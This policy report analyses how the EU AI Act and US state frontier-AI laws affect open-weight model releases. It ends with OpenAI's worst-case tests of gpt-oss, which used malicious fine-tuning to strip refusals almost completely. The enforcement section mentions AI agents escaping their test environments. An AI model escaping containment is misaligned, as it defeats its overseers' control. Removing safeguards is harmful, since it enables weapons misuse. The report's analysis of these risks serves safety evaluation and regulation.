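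The European Commission allows safety-related limits on use if they are proportionate and non-discriminatory. An acceptable use policy like the one for Amazon's Ergo might therefore be allowed, depending on its terms. A developer may also verify users' identities before a download, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must not charge for the model, and the guidelines define charging broadly. A model does not qualify if it is free for academics but not for businesses, if users must buy support to get access, or if the developer requires personal data for anything beyond security. Optional paid services are acceptable, including premium versions with extra features. A company can therefore publish weights and sell optional hosting and support without losing the exemption.

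### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Act places its duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and first makes it available in the EU. Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. SB 1047 would have used a fixed amount of compute instead.

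Someone who fine-tunes a published model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the original compute, or 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at the prices assumed earlier. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Judging by its training time, Dolphin, Howard's example of cheap fine-tuning, used less than a thousandth of the compute that the one-third rule allows.

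The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this limit. Hobbyists and ordinary businesses can therefore fine-tune open models without taking on a developer's duties. When a modifier becomes the provider of an ordinary model, its documentation only has to cover the changes. The provider of a modified systemic-risk model has the full set of extra duties.

The guidelines justify the limit partly on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and it should presumably consider them in its risk assessment. As under SB 1047, the developer has to consider cheap fine-tuning by third parties, but the Act doesn't require it to guarantee that every derivative is safe.

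### The Code of Practice for an open developer

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide drafted by independent experts. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A note by the drafters on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, all of which are closed models. A developer of an open-weight frontier model would have to meet the same commitments.

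The developer first writes a safety framework and confirms it at least two weeks before release. It must then assess four risks: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks.

The developer's tests have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. For an open model, this means fine-tuning it as an attacker would, because attackers will have the weights. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and may proceed only if the model meets them. By the time of release, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. It doesn't have to wait for approval, so an official's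 reluctance to approve an irreversible step can't by itself delay a release.

**Safeguards.** Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". One example given is filtering the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues tested and which would still protect a downloaded model. Another is monitoring inputs and outputs, which the developer can do only for copies it hosts. A third is staging access, including by not publishing the weights at first.

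The Code does not require developers to delay publication. If a model meets its developer's risk criteria only with monitoring, however, the developer could sell access but would have to keep the weights private. Like SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, this requirement would be a deliberate barrier that depends on how dangerous the model is.

The Code's cybersecurity commitment is easier for open developers to meet because they must protect the weights from theft only until they publish them. A closed model is also exempt if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. Here, the Code treats marginal risk much as Kapoor and colleagues do.

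Qualified external evaluators must also test the model before release. The developer can release the model without this testing if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty.

A developer can also skip external evaluation for any risk on which its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The new model must score no more than marginally higher on relevant benchmarks and must not pose any materially different danger. The developer also needs detailed information about the earlier model, including its weights. Developers automatically have this information for their own models but may lack it for a competitor's, even if the weights are public.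 A newcomer is therefore less likely to benefit than a company with several models already on the market.

Özcan and colleagues interpret the Code as encouraging open developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they can see little of how a model is used afterwards. They still have to monitor the model after release, but many of the suggested methods work for downloaded copies. Developers can collect reports from users, pay people who find flaws, and search code repositories, malware and online forums for signs of misuse. They must monitor usage directly only in their own products.

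The developer must also give some independent researchers free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights satisfies this for the public version, but the developer may have to arrange access to an internal version that refuses less. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the developer must report it within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The deadline runs from when the developer learns of the model's involvement, so an open developer does not break the rule just because it cannot monitor how the model is used on other people's computers.

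The Code's duty to "withdraw, or recall the model, as necessary" if its risk becomes unacceptable is the hardest to apply to open-weight models. An open-weight developer can do this only for the copies it hosts, and the Code does not specify whether that would be enough. A cautious developer might therefore require a wider safety margin before it releases any weights.

**Relief for smaller firms.** Small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed reports, assign risk oversight to one person, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, but they still have to do the testing. Their size also gives them little protection from the Act's maximum fine for model developers, which is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million.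 The Commission can impose a smaller fine, but the maximum matters to a lawyer advising on an open-weight release, which nobody can reverse.

### Who signed and why Meta refused

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral's signature is the most relevant to open weights because the company publishes the weights of many of its models. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had a tool for moderating inputs but no extensive safety framework like those of its competitors, so the Code would require it to do substantial new work for any model with systemic risk.

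Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He predicted it would slow the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. These objections apply to closed models as much as to open ones, so Meta's refusal is not in itself evidence of a barrier to open-weight releases.

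A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the Act's duties. The European Commission expects it to show how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers have published weights for most of the world but not for Europe. Meta's September 2024 terms for Llama 3.2 give people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to its multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Europeans may still use products that others build with these models, and the restriction doesn't apply to the text-only Llama 3.2 models. The Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, are all multimodal and have the same exclusion.

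These cases clearly meet the first condition for a de facto barrier, because Meta kept an open release out of a region, but the cause is less clear. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal model because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that the problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train on posts by European users and was unsure how to do this lawfully.

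The pattern of releases supports this explanation. Meta let Europeans download the text-only Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeded the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but excluded them from a multimodal Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters, which was far below the threshold. If the systemic-risk duties had been the reason, one would expect Meta to have withheld the larger model instead. The Act's ordinary duties don't explain the pattern either, because they apply to both text-only and multimodal models.

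The Llama 4 terms give no reason, but a rough calculation again points away from the systemic-risk rules. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion parameters at a time, and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than half the threshold. However, when Meta released Llama 4, the Act's duties for models were only four months away, so they may have influenced the decision.

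Data-protection law also affected Meta's closed products. In 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its chatbot after Ireland's data-protection regulator asked it to pause training on users' posts. The Llama exclusions are therefore good evidence that European regulation can keep open weights out of Europe, but they do little to show that frontier safety rules have this effect, or that regulation hinders open releases more than closed ones.

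Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, again without giving a reason. The UK had no equivalent of the AI Act, but its data-protection law derives from the GDPR. South Korea has both a data-protection law and a general AI law. Data protection is the more obvious common factor, although Tencent may have wanted to avoid several kinds of legal risk. The effect of the AI Act therefore cannot be inferred from these exclusions.

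A developer that excludes the EU can shift the Act's duties to another company. Suppose a firm outside Europe builds a product on an open model and sells it to Europeans. The European Commission would normally treat the model's developer as the provider, but if the developer has clearly ruled out any distribution or use in the EU, the firm selling the product becomes the provider. Tencent's exclusion might be broad enough to have this effect, but Meta's might not be, since its terms allow Europeans to use products that contain its models. If a rule led developers to adopt such exclusions, the duties would fall on companies that know much less about how the model works.

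### Open releases that continued

The Act evidently did not cut European businesses off from strong open models. Mistral kept publishing weights after the Act's model rules took effect, including those of Mistral Large 4, and so did Chinese developers. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 openly in July 2026, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* reported analysts' view that the model's size and capabilities narrowed the American lead. In October, a leading German technology company announced it was replacing Mistral's models with Chinese open ones, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026).

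These releases would be stronger evidence if the systemic-risk duties had clearly applied to the models. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 4 all came out after August 2025, so none gets the extra time to comply that the Act gives older models. Their legal classification as systemic-risk models depends on their training compute or on a decision by the Commission, and neither an open licence nor a high ranking is enough to determine it.

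An efficient developer can build a strong model below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3, the predecessor of V4, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same calculation as for Llama 4, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. V4 would have crossed it if DeepSeek had used a little over three times as much compute as for V3. Below the threshold, and without a designation, a developer with a suitable licence needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. Above it, the developer would have to notify the Commission and carry out the full set of duties, even if it were based in China.

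The continued releases are therefore evidence against the claim that the Act stops open publication in general. They are weaker evidence about models well above 10^25 FLOP, and no evidence about weights that a developer decided to keep private.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the AI Office described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and that it can use formal powers if these fail.

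The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, when it sent two groups of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients and that the Commission was reviewing the replies in October. It says the 30 or so replies concerned safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account connects them with copyright and training data.

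If Mondaq is right, the first formal pressure on many developers had little to do with dangerous capabilities. The duty to summarise training content applies to open and closed models alike. It could still be a problem for open developers, because Mozilla's review of open releases showed that developers who publish weights are not always willing to disclose their training data.

The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) mentions OpenAI models in particular, so the Commission was at least partly concerned about closed developers. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. A request for information does not mean that a company broke the law, and by mid-October the Commission had announced no penalty resulting from these requests.

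Open weights made model testing easier for the Commission. LB.ua reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre was testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers without having to negotiate special access with the developers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also testing several Chinese open models, but its access to the leading American closed models came from their developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

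If such tests found that a published model was too dangerous, the Commission could ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but this would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The Commission would have far more influence before publication, when the developer must notify it that the model will cross the threshold.

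## State transparency and audit laws after SB 1047

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. None of these laws relies on an exemption for open models. The EU does exempt some open models from some of its duties, so it has to define which models are open. The state laws mostly require steps a developer can take without controlling a model after release, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting a serious incident once it learns of one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template, which California adopted first.

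### SB 53, clause by clause

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The California Legislature's bill analysis (2025) lists three sponsors for SB 53, two of which, Economic Security California Action and Encode, had also sponsored SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

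A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before deployment. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs a downloaded model through each step would apparently fall outside the definition.

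SB 53 does not set a limit on acceptable risk. A company may write a framework that lets it publish the weights of a very capable model, as long as it then follows the framework. Following it is probably the hardest duty for an open developer. A company that promises to watch for users trying to build weapons can do so on its own chatbot but not on downloaded copies. It needs to make commitments that still work after release, such as fine-tuning the model as an attacker would before publishing it.

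A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently relax a limit, release a model's weights, and publish the justification weeks later. Public criticism might persuade a company to withdraw a closed model, but the company couldn't withdraw weights that people had already downloaded.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The act defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes both publishing weights and opening a chatbot to the public. The developer can put all this in an ordinary model card and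 does not need anyone's approval.

SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. An open-weight developer would take a legal risk if it advertised its safeguards as reliable while knowing that cheap fine-tuning removes them.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. As in the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

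One kind of reportable incident is the unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. Most open licences authorise modification, so this would rarely apply. If a licence prohibited removing safeguards, though, a fatal misuse of a copy altered in that way might count. A developer with a restrictive licence could therefore have slightly more to report than one with a permissive licence.

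Only the attorney general can seek the act's fines, which are at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

### What California dropped

The Future of Privacy Forum lists the main parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out: the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and fines based on the cost of training. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have restored audits starting in 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement.

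SB 53 also omits SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk and its requirement that developers take reasonable care over derivatives. These omissions probably matter most to open developers, because the two provisions could have stopped an open release under the final SB 1047, while the narrowed shutdown duty could not.

SB 53 never refers to open weights. It mentions the "open-source community" once, among the groups whose views California's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the act's definitions. The cybersecurity clause comes closest to addressing open release, because it covers only how a company protects "unreleased" weights, not weights it has already published.

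SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one clause. Both exclude dangers from publicly available information, but SB 53 does not treat information as publicly available if people can get it only from another foundation model. A developer therefore can't omit a danger from its assessment on the grounds that a rival's downloadable model already gives the same instructions. SB 1047 ruled out this argument only if it also covered the rival's model. The difference has limited consequences, because under SB 53 a developer must summarise a worrying assessment but may still release the model if its framework allows that.

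### Responsibility for modified models

Unlike SB 1047 and the EU's guidelines, SB 53 sets no level of fine-tuning at which responsibility passes to the modifier. It treats a person as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it on a few machines does not meet that threshold, and the original developer has no express duty to test or report on the modified version.

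This leaves a gap. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result may well be a frontier model. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so on a natural reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it.

New York's amended law uses the same definition. Illinois shortened it to cover a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the original training run. A court could conceivably read this wording as covering the second company. Covering a hobbyist as well would be an odd result, although a hobbyist would have none of the duties reserved for large developers.

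### The revenue line as an indirect exemption

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold applies whether or not a model is open, but it tends to help open developers because they earn less from people who run the model themselves. Suppose a start-up spends $150 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, publishes the weights, and earns $40 million a year from hosting. SB 1047 would have covered the start-up in full. Under SB 53, it needs no framework and only has to publish a short report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers. A closed rival with the same training budget but $600 million in annual revenue would have all of SB 53's duties.

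This largely resolves the concern about fixed costs for the developers most exposed to them, but it does not help Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, whose total revenue counts even if their open models earn nothing.

The disadvantage of this threshold is that a model's danger has little to do with its developer's revenue. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could publish a model that helps people make weapons without having written a framework. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law. The threshold also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

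SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, and its revenue test is not limited to American sales. A conglomerate like Tencent would be a large developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold. Whether an independent start-up like Moonshot AI qualified would depend on its own revenue, since investors count as affiliates only if they control the company. California might find it hard to collect a fine from a developer with no assets in the United States.

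Many open models have stayed below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of where their developers were based. Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that amount. DeepSeek V3 used about 3%, by the rough calculation used for the EU's threshold. A developer that stays below the threshold has no duties as a frontier developer, even if it is wealthy.

### New York removes its ban on risky releases

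New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. That version barred the deployment of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* defines this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's use, storage or release of a model. The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing, so it would have covered the start-up with $40 million in revenue.

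This ban could have become a barrier the same way as SB 1047's. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the ban "strict liability", which seems too strong for a rule about unreasonable risk. It also notes that the bill held a developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the harm was a probable consequence of them. This limit would have protected open developers from some claims about misuse by strangers.

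Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and she signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repeals the original provisions, including the ban, and replaces them with ones very close to SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, links the changes to pressure from the technology industry, but this does not establish that open weights were the reason.

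The replacement also changed which incidents developers must report. The older list included "malicious use" of model weights, according to the National Law Review, and open developers could have found it hard to tell how much misuse that covered. The amended text uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but that period starts only when they determine that one occurred or learn enough to believe that one did.

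New York added one condition on release. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the act does not let the regulator reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, compared with a minimum of $1 million a day in Hawley and Blumenthal's federal testing bill.

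The filing rule could apply to foreign open developers, because the act covers models deployed or operating even partly in New York. A closed developer could block New York users, but a developer that posts weights publicly can only use its licence to forbid New Yorkers from using them, which would be hard to enforce. A large Chinese developer with an open frontier model would therefore probably have to file, though filing would take little work.

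Another clause should reassure open developers because it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else, such as the person who fine-tuned the model, was responsible for a catastrophe. But the regulator may add reporting and publication requirements by rule, so the duties could grow.

### Illinois and the annual audit

The policy-tracking firm MultiState noted in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* that neither New York nor California had kept a requirement for outside audits, and predicted that safety advocates would try again. Within months, Illinois adopted such a requirement in SB 315. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins (2026) call the audit a significant new obligation with no counterpart in the other two states.

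| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Revenue line for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Filing required to deploy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
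| Maximum fine for later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever unredacted material it reasonably needs. It then reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the act's framework and transparency rules, and on the quality of the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

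The auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules, including the developer's own, and does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer does not need to pass an audit before releasing a model. This avoids the problem with the auditor's certificate in the June 2024 draft of SB 1047.

An audit can still be less useful for an open model. Suppose an auditor finds that a company released a model months earlier without running a test its framework required. The company can run the test late and, if necessary, restrict the model if it is closed. If the weights are public, the company can warn people, but the correction will mostly benefit its next model.

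Drafters can easily assume that developers control a model after release, as one minor clause shows. The developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed", plus five years. It is unclear when a downloadable model stops being deployed, since other people may share copies long after the developer removes its own. The burden is small because a cautious company can keep the reports forever, but the same uncertainty would have mattered far more in a duty to shut a model down.

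The audit is likely to be the most expensive requirement in these state laws for most large open-weight developers. A closed company of the same size would pay a similar amount, and a developer below the revenue threshold would pay nothing.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported opposing bills in Illinois, Fortune (2026) reported. The bill OpenAI supported would have shielded frontier developers from liability for some disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The two companies later disagreed about how far Massachusetts should go beyond the Illinois audit.

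### Two proposals in Massachusetts

Massachusetts senators put their AI rules in S.3178, an economic development bill. The first version required large frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue them for violations, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Under that version, a commission would consider whether to require outside audits. In the Massachusetts Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026), Senator Rush proposed that large developers also publish a risk report.

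A stronger Massachusetts proposal, under discussion by September, would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic and AI safety groups supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI wrote to legislators in August asking them to follow Illinois's approach.

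The disagreement was about what outsiders should examine and how often. OpenAI preferred having an auditor check once a year whether a company had followed the rules, while Anthropic backed a proposal for evaluators to examine the models themselves three times a year. All three companies keep their best models closed, so this was not a dispute between open and closed developers.

Repeated evaluation is useful for open-weight models because people keep finding new ways to fine-tune them or connect them to other tools. A model that seemed safe at release may be more dangerous months later. Published weights can't be recalled, but a later evaluation can warn the people who would have to defend against misuse. Outsiders can also evaluate published weights without the developer's cooperation, as the European Commission's researchers do. This somewhat weakens the case for making the developer pay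 for every evaluation.

The four-month schedule does not have to delay a release, because it follows the calendar rather than release dates. It would become a barrier to open release if the law also required developers to withdraw a model after a bad result.

The bill had not become law by early September 2026. The Senate had passed it just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026), and the House had already approved its own economic development package by 148 to 2. A conference committee from both chambers had to agree on a final text, including whether to keep the evaluations. The bill could still pass after the traditional deadline of 31 July because new rules let legislators vote on conference bills after that date, as Healy explains in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026).

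The pattern so far supports the finding in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. That has been good for open developers, but the enacted laws give these states little power to stop a dangerous open release.

### The first year under SB 53

Large companies continued to publish weights after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Both companies are far above the act's revenue threshold, so if either model used more than 10^26 operations in training, its developer released the weights while subject to every duty in the act.

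These two releases show that a large company can still publish weights under SB 53, but they are weak evidence about anything more. They do not show whether another company delayed a model or kept it closed. SB 53 may also have changed little about how the largest companies make these decisions, since the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily.

California's official records are unlikely to show whether SB 53 discourages open-weight releases. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual summaries of safety incidents in January 2027, but these will be anonymous and will not cover models that companies chose not to release. Developers publish transparency reports only for models they deploy, so a company that kept its weights private because of SB 53 would not appear in either source. A licence that excluded Californians, as some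 of Meta's licences exclude Europeans, would be better evidence that the law affects releases.

If SB 53 stops an open release, the most likely cause is the company's own framework. A framework might allow a model above some level of danger only if the company can monitor the model's users. Publishing the weights would then break the company's promise, and California's attorney general could seek a fine. The company could avoid this by writing a more permissive framework, so the law's effect on open weights depends heavily on what each developer has promised.

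## Release decisions under company safety frameworks: OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Meta both adopted safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow one. OpenAI, which sold access to its models, decided in 2025 to release one with open weights. Meta had become known for its downloadable models but started to withhold some of them.

### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss

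OpenAI's gpt-oss was its first open language model in half a decade, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The company had planned to release it in June 2025, but Sam Altman postponed it twice. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reported that he attributed the first delay, of at least a month, to "something unexpected and quite amazing" in the company's research.

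Altman announced the second delay in July, a few days before the new launch date, and gave safety as the reason. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired from service (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025), about three weeks later than Altman had last planned.

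### The worst-case tests

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before deciding whether to release it. They wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model after downloading it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused harmful requests, which shows little about the risks of a deliberately altered version.

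The researchers therefore simulated an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in dangerous subjects, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues tested the model for biology and cybersecurity risks. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from dangerous in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

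The framework rates a capability as "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help they could not otherwise get in creating known biological threats.

The first round of fine-tuning brought the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. In the second round, the researchers trained the model to do better in each subject and to use tools such as a web browser. Most of the tests used harmless tasks, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures or solving puzzles from hacking competitions, as stand-ins for dangerous work.

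The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. The open models were the baseline for marginal risk, since anyone could already download them. The comparison with o3 gave a rough check on absolute risk because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a persistent user might get out of the closed service.

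The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and scored lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. When gpt-oss had neither fine-tuning nor a browser, at least one other open model did about as well on most tests. Even the fine-tuned version was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

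Fine-tuning gpt-oss made hardly any difference to its cybersecurity performance, and no version did better than o3. Without hints, every model failed every task that involved breaking into a simulated network. The fine-tuned model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These problems were unrelated to hacking knowledge, so extra training in cybersecurity did not help much.

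Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models but would not advance them much. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### How far the results can be trusted

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI, and the results were somewhat less reassuring. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so the comparison does not show how far gpt-oss was ahead of the best open model when gpt-oss was released. METR, which evaluates frontier models, and other outsiders commented on the research, but OpenAI made the release decision itself.

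The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, and compared its worst case with the ordinary versions of other open models, which exaggerates its relative danger. But they may have underestimated its absolute danger, since a patient attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

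OpenAI's filtering seems to have achieved little. The company cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this cut. O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every flagged document, had much better results with small models. A developer that wants to rely on filtering probably has to be much stricter than OpenAI was.

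### What would happen to a model rated High

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that the model stayed below the High capability threshold even after an attack and was not far ahead of other open models. The first reason would not apply to a model that reached High.

OpenAI can still sell a closed model at the High level. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that carries out tasks, as High in biology and published its safety documentation on 17 July 2025, before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT Agent, but it could not monitor downloaded copies of an open model, and it had just found in its own experiment that an attacker could remove the model's refusals almost completely.

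OpenAI could still argue that other open models were equally dangerous, so publishing one more would make little difference. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that of existing models. For example, if serious danger began at a score of 90 and the best open model scored 70, five developers could each publish a model four points better than the last. Each could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would reach 90.

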